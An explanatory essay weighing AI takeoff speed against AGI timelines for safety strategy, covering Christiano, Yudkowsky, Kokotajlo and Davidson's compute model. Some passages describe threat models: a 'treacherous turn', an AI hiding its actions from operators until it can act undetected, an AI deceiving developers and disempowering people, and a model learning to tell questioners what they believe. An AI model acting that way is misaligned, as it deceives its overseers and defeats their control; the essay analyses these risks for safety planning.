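# Whether takeoff speed or AGI timelines matters more for AI safety strategy

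## Arrival date, takeoff speed and Christiano's 2018 case for gradual change

AI safety strategy is about deciding which research to fund, which policies to press for, whom to train, and in what order. Many of these choices rest on forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks about as well as a human professional. Two kinds of forecast matter most. Timelines are forecasts of when AGI, or some other named level of AI, will arrive. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having a significant influence on the world to having an overwhelming one.

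A planner with limited people and money may have to decide whether to study more closely when AGI will arrive or how the years around its arrival will unfold. The arrival date determines how long preparation can last. A training programme that needs six years to produce its first researchers is a poor investment if AGI is three years off. Takeoff speed affects the situation those researchers will face when they start work. Buck Shlegeris argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that very basic views about what safety workers' job is depend on whether AI is already a big deal just before AGI emerges.

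Early or late arrival can go with a fast or a slow takeoff, and each pairing leaves the planner in a different position.

| | Slow takeoff (years) | Fast takeoff (days to months) |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI arrives early** | Little time to prepare, then several years of visible change in which to learn and respond | Little time to prepare, and almost none once the change starts |
| **AGI arrives late** | Long preparation, then several years of visible change | Long preparation, mostly without sight of the systems that matter, then a sudden transition |

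In theory, late AGI with a slow takeoff is the most comfortable combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* agrees, because this combination allows more time before takeoff than early AGI with a slow takeoff, and the same amount during it. But the paper argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early, so forecasts of arrival date and takeoff speed are distinct but not independent.

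Writers also measure takeoff between different start and end points. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives the time scales from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Other people call a transition of four or five years slow, though it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

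### The 2014 case for preferring a slow takeoff

In 2014 the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, published a short paper on speeds of takeoff by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. They defined takeoff as the period from when AI first comes near human level to when it either far exceeds people in almost all areas or does almost all economically productive work. Fast meant months, weeks or days, and slow meant years or decades. They noted that people had argued a good deal about which speed was more likely, and much less about which was better.

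Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred a slow takeoff, mainly because they expected much more safety work to get done. Nobody knows what form AGI will take, so early safety research may turn out not to help with the problem that eventually comes up. During a slow takeoff, researchers would have a much better idea of what they faced and could adjust, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought could make the research several times more valuable. They also expected many more people to join in. Once AGI looked imminent, public support for safety work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total amount of work might grow to hundreds of times everything done before. Some research has to be done in sequence, so adding people late cannot fully make up for lost years, but they judged that the volume of extra work would outweigh this. A slower takeoff also leaves more time for sequential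 work.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also thought a slow takeoff would spread power more evenly. A company that had developed AGI commercially would probably license copies, and competitors would have time to catch up. They were not sure this "multipolar" outcome was good overall, but it would probably keep the balance of power closer to what it is now in the short term, and it would be less exposed to the failure of any single system. One such failure is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

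From this they concluded that people with any chance to influence events should generally push towards a slow takeoff. They also thought safety researchers should generally direct today's work at a fast takeoff, because so little other work would get done in that case that each extra piece would count for more. These recommendations are compatible, since people can prepare for a fast takeoff while trying to make it less likely. In their view, it would be a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing an overall strategy, because the strategy may itself change how likely a fast takeoff is. They worried, for instance, that safety advocates who publicise the power of recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI) could encourage people to design such systems.

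Their discussion of neuromorphic AGI, which copies the workings of the brain, shows how the two implications can conflict. Safety researchers had argued against it because it would be hard to understand and control. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agreed that this would be bad in a fast takeoff. But a system that is opaque to its makers may also be opaque to itself, and so less able to improve itself quickly. Someone mainly concerned with avoiding a fast takeoff might therefore prefer it.

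"Several times" and "hundreds of times" are guesses with no model behind them, and the larger one depends on society noticing AGI coming and acting on it. The advice to researchers is also weaker if a fast takeoff is close to hopeless, because extra work aimed at it would then achieve little, however neglected it is. A reader made nearly the same point beneath the paper. The reply was that this justified some adjustment, but only a modest one, because none of the arguments about how hard the safety problem is seemed very robust.

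### Christiano's argument

In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered which takeoff speed to expect, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord had asked which was preferable. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had debated Christiano's question in 2008. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as industrialisation did, while Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) retells the dispute and describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, although Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

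Christiano thought the two sides disagreed more about the years before superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) than about superintelligence itself. He argued that because a worse version of something is easier to build, somebody will probably have a slightly worse AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one.

The argument depends mostly on Christiano's next claim, that the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. He reasoned that people can see AGI would be valuable, so they will invest heavily and try to make the technology more useful at each stage. If some design change would make an AI much more useful, they will look for it early.

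Christiano also made an economic argument for gradual change, in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) revisited in a written exchange. Suppose a company can raise a given sum to train an AGI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have raised half that sum for an AGI that would merely transform the world, and would have had six months of absurd profits. He applied the same reasoning to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. A rival could have spent less, earlier, on a considerable military advantage and used it to take the leader's resources. By this reasoning, weaker AI transforms the world before the most powerful AI arrives.

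Christiano believed that the history of technology mostly supported his case for gradual change, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He thought the best argument against it was the difference between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are similar even though only humans build spaceships. If a slightly worse AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and a fast takeoff would look likely.

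Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. It selected them for survival and reproduction, and such skill helps little with either in a chimpanzee's life, so simple changes that would have greatly improved it could go unmade for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap when it opens one. Christiano argued that AI companies will care about usefulness, so they should not miss such large and easy gains. This considerably weakens the analogy. Intelligence may still have thresholds, but the chimpanzee case is poor evidence for one.

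Christiano answered several other arguments for a fast takeoff by pointing to an intermediate stage. He argued that current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be quick, so AI in between should fall somewhere in the middle. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is excellent at it. By the time humans are fully removed from a process, they should be adding only modestly to output, so their removal should not suddenly clear a bottleneck. Some argue that AGI needs one missing "secret sauce", but he thought such discoveries were uncommon in the history of technology and saw no reason for AGI to be different.

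An intermediate stage could be short or long, and in 2021 Yudkowsky pressed Christiano hardest on how long it would last. Christiano estimated in the same exchange that once AI's output in a field becomes comparable to that of humans, AI would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. Even on his view, progress could be very fast after that. Once AI has doubled the speed of AI research, he said, it might take another six months to double it again, and then three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into twelve months.

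Christiano also thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. His case for gradual change therefore assumes that developers use each generation of AI as it becomes available.

### The growth test

Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of economic output, so that two people could bet on it. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. He used output as a proxy because he thought it was a good barometer of AI's other large effects, including military ones. Yudkowsky and others later debated the separate question of whether dangerous AI would show up in growth figures in time.

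If output doubles in *n* years at a steady rate, the yearly growth rate is 2^(1/*n*) − 1. An eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9% a year, a four-year doubling about 19%, a two-year doubling about 41%, and a one-year doubling 100%. By Alexander's figure, world output doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling therefore means growth at nearly seven times the usual pace, even before growth speeds up further.

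Without the word "complete," the test would be trivial, because any year in which output doubles also falls within a longer period in which output doubles. AI Impacts therefore required the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins.

If world output grows by 3%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% in successive years, it rises from 100 to about 212 over the first four years and doubles in the fifth, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth instead stays at 3% for four years and then jumps to 100%, output reaches only about 113 before the one-year doubling begins, and the takeoff counts as fast. In both cases the world goes from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling within five years.

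Christiano later used a simple model to show what could produce the first kind of path. The model adds AI output to human output, which is fixed at 100. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1.2 and the total about 101, so the total almost doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 12.5, and total output has not come close to doubling over the previous four years. On these assumptions, the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is roughly a tripling of AI output each year. In reality, people and AI often produce more together than they would separately, which Christiano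 thought would make takeoff slower.

AI Impacts searched historical estimates of world output for cases that would fail Christiano's test, in which output doubled in *n* years without having first doubled in 4*n* years. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and something similar most likely happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution did not fail the test. Both exceptions are uncertain because the estimates for prehistory are sparse, but they suggest that a takeoff too fast to pass the test would be rare, though not unprecedented.

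Christiano cared about the test because of its implications for strategy. He pictured AGI arriving in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". He thought believers in a fast takeoff were planning for a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If he was right, it would be obvious that AI was transforming the world well before the point of greatest danger. Researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policy-makers would have some time to understand and respond. He did not find this especially reassuring, because it would all happen within a few years of very rapid change, and people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

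### Why "slow" can mean sooner

One of the essay's headings is "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The claim holds the date of superintelligence fixed, for example at 2040. If takeoff is fast, AI may have done little to the economy by 2036. If it is slow in Christiano's sense, economic output in 2036 may already be on course to double in four years. At every date before 2040, AI is more powerful and has larger effects on the slow path. Yudkowsky objected to fixing the date, because when superintelligence becomes achievable also depends on how AI progress works. Someone who starts from the present instead may well expect superintelligence to arrive later on the slow path.

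The term "slow takeoff" has misled people who follow the subject closely. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon recalled having long thought it meant a takeoff that takes more calendar time, which people now usually discuss as long or short timelines. Christiano added to the confusion because he expected both a smoother takeoff and a later AGI. Raemon thought a smooth takeoff might, on average, even take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would contribute to further AI development throughout, and worried that policy-makers who heard "slow" would assume they had longer to act. Raemon preferred the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

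"Continuous" and "discontinuous" are more exact terms. Progress is continuous if it doesn't jump suddenly above the earlier trend, however steep that trend is. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander gives the example of the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

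## Yudkowsky's replies from 2021 and what each view asks of researchers

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay part by part in a chat room, then argued with him for about two hours. Christiano expected AI to change the world gradually before it became powerful enough to take over, and Yudkowsky mostly did not. Christiano also thought people would probably see the danger more clearly as it approached, while Yudkowsky expected them to miss it or respond badly. The distinction between these two disputes matters for planning because a slow takeoff helps only if people use the extra time.

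### Whether change will be gradual

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one, but not that it would have nearly as large an effect. He argued that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have much less than 10% of the impact. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth as many transactions. His example from AI was DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which added little to earlier techniques but broke the trend in Go performance.

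Yudkowsky's main physical example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of material that scientists assembled at the University of Chicago. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it was useless as a source of power. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 divides the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold. AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it, but perhaps by only a month or an hour.

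Concealment could produce another threshold. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it. An AI certain that it could hide everything would have no such reason to wait. A small gain in ability would then cause a sudden change in behaviour, and the operators would have seen only good behaviour until then.

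Yudkowsky also thought that regulation and slow institutions would keep weaker AI from showing up in growth figures. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, so designing one in an hour would gain little when permission to sell it takes years. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. If so, the four-year doubling in Christiano's growth test would never happen. Christiano thought it unlikely that the whole world would hold back. He said AI could raise output in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, even if some governments refused to allow it.

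On self-improvement, Christiano argued that if one system could reach superintelligence in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month and got there first. This only partly answers the reactor example, because a pile with a factor of 0.999 does not run away at all, even slowly. Just above the threshold, though, growth can be slow. The number of neutrons doubles about every 700 generations at a factor of 1.001, and about every 7,000 at 1.0001. Even if self-improvement has a threshold, the length of the takeoff depends on how quickly developers move past it, and neither man had a measurement of that.

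Yudkowsky also returned to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. He agreed with Christiano that progress should follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim at usefulness, which evolution did not. But evolution selected human brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, and those brains turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. It took fairly few genes to get from something like a chimpanzee to a human. He concluded that some small design changes bring large gains in many fields at once, whatever the designer is aiming at. He thought Christiano had found a reason AI might differ from evolution, then treated smooth progress as the default without showing that it was.

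The human case shows that a very general design is possible. It is much weaker evidence about when developers will find one, or whether they will first build shallower systems that are useful enough to transform the economy. Yudkowsky thought that the AI of 2021 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", covering many tasks without much depth, and conceded that its training methods leaned a little towards Christiano's path. He could not rule out that such systems would have huge effects, but he saw no reason to make that the main expectation.

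Christiano's case also depends on how much has been invested in the field. He thought AlphaGo had jumped ahead because a large laboratory entered a field in which individual programmers had set the records. He expected AGI to come from an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars and made the easy improvements. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky replied that important prototypes often come from the edge of a busy field, as the Wright brothers' aircraft did. He accused Christiano of assuming a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's word for valuable facts that people could know but few do.

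Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out almost nothing before the end, which made it hard to test. They did find one sign that both would recognise, which was AI clearly causing world output to grow by 10% in a year. Yudkowsky said that would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano thought such a year was very likely to come before any catastrophe.

### Probabilities and the Olympiad forecast

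Christiano's estimate of about 30% was for a fast takeoff as defined by his own growth test. In a later discussion, he put 10–20% on the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined. Yudkowsky gave no figure in the September exchange, but called the absence of a four-year doubling "massively overdetermined". Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why Yudkowsky would put the chance of a slow takeoff far below 30%. For a slow takeoff, AI has to become capable of doubling world output in four years without leading to superintelligence during those years, companies have to choose to build and use it for that purpose, and regulators have to let them. Four independent conditions, each 60% likely, would all hold about 13% of the time. The real conditions are probably not independent, since governments may well be more willing to allow AI if companies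 are already making large profits from it.

The two men did manage to record different forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems in which about 8% of the school students who compete win gold medals (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold standard at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would have that ability by the end of 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

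AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, and that Olympiad coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI's model solved the same five. According to OpenAI's statement in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, it had the same time limits as the students and no tools or internet access. Both systems failed on the sixth problem, which was by far the hardest that year. Christiano confirmed that the gold-medal forecast had come true.

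Yudkowsky had given an AI reaching gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result is two-to-one evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit. If no AI had reached gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano thought it reasonable to change one's trust in either man by less than this, since neither had thought about the question very carefully.

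The medal is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano had written in advance that a gold might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that he would move less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems. He had also warned that few people had invested in automated theorem proving and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. A surprise there would reveal little about progress in a field with heavy investment. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points to luck in the choice of problems: the five that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

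DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, with 28 points, although they needed experts to translate the problems and two to three days of computing. A silver followed by a gold a year later is compatible with gradual improvement. Christiano had expected AI to take longer to reach gold, which is a mistake about timelines more than about the shape of progress.

### Losing control before output accelerates

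Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected to using world output as the measure. He argued that planners should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI could cause both that loss and faster growth, but each may require different AI abilities and come after a different delay. An AI that has deceived its developers might only need to neutralise its opponents to cause that loss, while a useful product has to spread through the world economy before it shows up in the statistics.

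Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse it, yet growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. He admitted the comparison is loose, but it shows that power can shift decisively long before growth speeds up. He preferred to judge a takeoff by what happens before the point of no return: whether there are warning shots (visible events that give clear evidence of AI danger while people can still respond), how aware people are of the risk, how many actors hold power, and how strange the world has become.

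According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not convinced and still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano thought developers could bring AI products to market much faster than earlier technologies, within the months or years before much better versions arrived. The disagreement therefore depends on how long it takes to bring an AI product to market and how long it takes for a much better version to arrive. Nobody has measured either delay for AI near the human level.

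Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense and about 85% by Christiano's test. After OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model in late 2024, he said recent progress made a fast takeoff by that test look even more likely, because it made timelines look shorter. If superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker AI has little time to spread through the economy and double it.

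Current growth gives his argument some support. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported in October that the International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026. That is close to the usual pace and far short of a four-year doubling, which is consistent with both Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's. But if superintelligence arrived within four years and output then doubled in a year, growth would have to rise enormously almost at once for the takeoff to count as slow. A takeoff that fails this test could still include several years in which AI itself was visibly improving, and safety researchers could use those years.

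### Whether gradual change would help

Christiano's essay predicted that incredibly powerful AI would emerge when "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky compared this with the response to Covid-19. He argued that the danger was plain and the waves of infection were fairly predictable, yet the US Food and Drug Administration kept to its leisurely pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He granted that the world was, in a sense, alarmed, but said politicians did not even consider the measures he thought obvious when they met. He presented this as a general point about how people imagine the future, separate from the question of takeoff speed.

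Yudkowsky was equally doubtful that developers would read the early signs correctly. He expected developers to be pleased with an AI's behaviour when it first began to avoid actions they would object to. If they recognised the danger and stopped, he thought they would fail to make the system safe, and somebody else would go ahead. He could therefore accept Christiano's four-year doubling of world output and still expect everyone to die.

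Covid-19 is only one case, and Yudkowsky focused mainly on what governments failed to do. It gives reason to doubt that visible danger brings a competent response, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's hope for hundreds of times more safety work depends only on many people joining in, though those who join late and in a panic may not do the right work.

A fast takeoff may have one advantage, which is that it involves a clear step somebody must decide to take. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares it with starting a particle collider at CERN or setting off the first atomic bomb, and contrasts these with climate change, which builds up gradually. The essay's guess is that people would halt a project if they could tell which one was dangerous and had clear arguments for the danger. This guess rests on very few examples, and Yudkowsky's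 view gives a reason to doubt it, since the dangerous project may look safe until it is too late if concealment works as he described.

### Choosing research under each view

Shlegeris discussed the practical consequences in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. In a fast takeoff, the risk of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it already is, so people worried about it will have to do most of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). They should identify the technical problems that need solving and work on them directly. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in weaker commercial systems, and industry works on them for its own reasons. The worried minority should then try to predict which parts industry will miss.

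This changed how Shlegeris saw two well-known proposals. In debate, AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. In iterated distillation and amplification, people use existing AI systems to help train and evaluate better ones. Shlegeris now thought companies would adopt simple versions of both anyway, because they are obvious things to try, though it was less clear that companies would push them to their limits. On this view, the early papers were more an analysis of where ordinary practice would lead than the invention of something nobody else would have used.

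Suppose a small team has three years and wants people to be able to trust AI answers they cannot check. If the team expects a fast takeoff, it might choose debate. It would build the basic version, look for cases where a misleading argument wins, and try to fix them before AGI arrives, since nobody else is likely to do it.

If the team expects a slow takeoff, it can leave basic debate to companies that need reliable products. It might work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes how a model can learn either to tell the truth or to say whatever its questioner will believe. When the questioner is right, both habits produce the same answers, so training on those cases doesn't favor truthful answers. When the questioner is wrong, the pleasing answer may even score better. Customers would be satisfied and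 ordinary product tests could miss the fault, so this is a plausible problem for outsiders to work on.

In a slow takeoff, the choice therefore depends on what the team expects companies to do. If companies notice the fault early, the team will have duplicated their work, and if they neglect debate, nobody will have worked on it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that working directly on technical problems is valuable now even if takeoff is certain to be slow. If takeoff lasts N years and the research takes N + 1, research that starts when takeoff does will finish too late, however large N is. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, he doubted that extra researchers could fully make up for a late start. He also argued that some results are worth much more if they come early. For example, it would be far better to have a proof that AGI built with current methods could never be safe now,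 while people could still choose another path, than in five years.

Byrnes added that every group able to train AGI would have to understand and apply the solution, and that ideas such as evolution and plate tectonics took decades to be accepted. One reader objected that concern about bias in machine learning had become a near-consensus in about five years. Byrnes answered that the concern had spread faster than any agreed practice. He wanted AGI safety to become like bridge safety, with established rules that the law requires and everybody follows.

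The total must therefore include time for acceptance as well as research. If the whole job takes R years and begins S years before a takeoff that lasts N years, it finishes in time only if S + N is at least R. A ten-year job can succeed in a four-year takeoff if people start six years beforehand. If takeoff is only three years away, the same job fails unless takeoff lasts at least seven years or people shorten the work.

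## Davidson's 2023 model and the trade between an earlier date and a longer takeoff

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate how long takeoff would last, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued mainly from historical cases and analogies. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (20%-AI) to AI that could readily automate all of them (100%-AI), with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson estimated that 20%-AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

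These milestones describe what AI could do, whether or not anybody uses it. Davidson therefore separated capabilities takeoff (how fast AI's abilities grow) from impact takeoff (how fast its effects on the world grow). He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. If AGI does what people intend, he thought its use would take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of tasks, because of ordinary delays, opposition from workers and caution. If it doesn't, its effects could come very suddenly, when AI systems realise that they can disempower people and try to do so.

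In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gave several reasons to care about the length of takeoff. A faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, he also expected a faster takeoff to leave less time for research on systems close to the dangerous ones, and to concentrate power in fewer hands. A slow takeoff makes planning harder in one way, because weaker AI may change the world so much that specific plans go out of date. Davidson thought this might favour building general influence instead.

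### How the model works

The model tracks effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that use it. If better algorithms get the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles. For the largest training run, it is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

As effective compute rises, AI can automate more tasks. The model assumes that once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and put much more money into chips, research and training. AI also takes over some of the research. Both changes speed up progress in hardware and algorithms, which raises effective compute further and lets AI automate still more tasks.

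The effect of partial automation depends on how much the remaining human work limits total output. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half and roughly double their output. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, but the extra gain is limited because the project still needs the human half. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. At 20% the gain is between 1.25 and about 2 times, at 50% between 2 and 8, and at 75% between 4 and 64. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late in the takeoff.

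Davidson's best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can perform 20% of tasks. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, crossing that gap takes log(10,000)/log(*g*) years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cross a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 5.7 years |
| 20 times | 3.1 years |
| 100 times | 2 years |

Davidson thought growth during takeoff would probably exceed fivefold a year and could reach a hundredfold. None of these cases requires a sudden jump. He gave only about a 6% chance to a large discontinuity around the human level, which he defined as more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate happening all at once.

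The size of the gap is very uncertain. In humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points, and a long extrapolation from this suggests that a hundredfold increase in training might be enough to cross the gap. Language models suggest a wider gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or about 90,000-fold. AI may also be far better at some tasks than at others, which would let it automate the first 20% long before the rest. He considered anything from a tenfold gap to a hundred-million-fold gap plausible, which at fivefold annual growth would take between 1.4 and 11.4 years to cross.

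In the full simulation, growth speeds up as the loop runs, so no single rate applies. With Davidson's best guesses for the inputs, takeoff lasts about five years if AI helps with the work and about 12 if it doesn't. Epoch AI then ran the model 10,000 times with varied inputs, and the median takeoff was 2.9 years. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a public website where anyone can change the inputs.

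Davidson adjusted these results for things the model leaves out. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he estimated in 2023 that takeoff had about a 10% chance of lasting under three months, 25% under a year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten. He called these estimates "not robust". He also guessed that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, unless people chose to go slower.

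Among other things, the model leaves out data as an input and assumes that people put each AI system to use immediately. It also cannot predict when AI will become better than humans at persuasion or deception. A dangerous ability could appear early in the period, so the model doesn't support reading "three years" as three years of safe preparation.

### Two links between date and speed

If AGI is easier to build than people thought, it arrives sooner and takeoff is also faster. Takeoff is faster partly because the gap between 20%-AI and AGI cannot be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI. Developers will also have reached 20%-AI while using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they can still raise that share quickly. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement for AGI, measured with 2020 algorithms, from about 10³⁶ operations to about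 10³¹, the median date for 100%-AI moved from 2043 to late 2033 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

The relationship reverses if the difficulty of AGI stays fixed. A slower takeoff then means that 20%-AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research, so AGI comes sooner. In Davidson's model, shortening takeoff by two years delays 100%-AI by about three years.

Davidson's ratio is enough to work out what a planner gains and loses, though the example here is not his. Suppose 20%-AI is four years away and takeoff will last three years. Cutting takeoff to one year delays 100%-AI by three years, from seven years away to ten, so takeoff starts five years later.

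| | Three-year takeoff | One-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Years before takeoff** | 4 | 9 |
| **Years during takeoff** | 3 | 1 |
| **Total years until 100%-AI** | 7 | 10 |

The one-year takeoff allows five more years of preparation but lasts two fewer years. If a year during takeoff is worth *w* years beforehand, the longer takeoff is better only if 2*w* is greater than 5, or *w* is greater than 2.5. More generally, if shortening takeoff by one year delays AGI by *k* years, the break-even value of *w* is 1 + *k*.

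The answer depends on the kind of research. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's guesses about how much more research would get done during a slow takeoff would easily exceed 2.5. But for research that has to happen in sequence and finish before takeoff ends, like the job Byrnes described, a year before takeoff counts as much as a year during it. A nine-year job would finish in time with the one-year takeoff in this example but not with the three-year one.

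The ratio of three to two comes from trying different settings in one model, and it may not hold for settings far from those. A single value for *w* is also a simplification, because researchers may learn much more in the first year with nearly dangerous systems than in the third.

### Altman's case for arriving early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" that many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. Coordination seemed easier on short timelines, he wrote, and a slower takeoff seemed more likely because there would be less of a compute overhang, which is available computing power that nobody has yet used for AI. Using that power all at once could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

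Two outside writers tried to reconstruct the strongest version of this argument, but neither fully accepted it. They thought coordination might be easier while there were only a few leading developers, all Western and most openly worried about AI risk. Training also needed so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. A ban on large training runs would create an overhang by letting chips accumulate, and the first developer to resume could make a large jump. A leading company might therefore reduce the danger by using chips as they become available, even if this brings AGI forward.

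The argument also works only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. The reconstruction gives plausible reasons for this. Researchers can run experiments on powerful systems, governments usually regulate in response to things they can see, and people can get used to AI gradually. But the reconstruction gives no number to compare with 2.5.

Davidson's model supports part of this case. If AGI comes early because it is easy to build, takeoff is faster, so early AGI does not by itself make a slow takeoff likely. The model gives more support to the overhang argument because it includes one kind of overhang, the share of the world's chips that developers have not yet put into their largest training run. In a simplified version without automation, effective compute grows about tenfold every 2.5 years once the share in use stops rising, so a 10,000-fold gap would take ten years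 to cross. If developers can cover a factor of ten by using a larger share of existing chips, crossing the gap takes about 7.5 years, and a factor of a hundred cuts it to about five. Using those chips before takeoff starts would therefore make takeoff longer.

But this does not show how much earlier AGI would arrive. The ratio of three years to two describes the effect of changing the gap between 20%-AI and AGI, and a company's spending doesn't change that gap. The case for going faster is good only if losing a little time before takeoff adds a lot of time during it. The case is weaker if the company's demand for chips leads manufacturers to build more of them, since the overhang may never run out.

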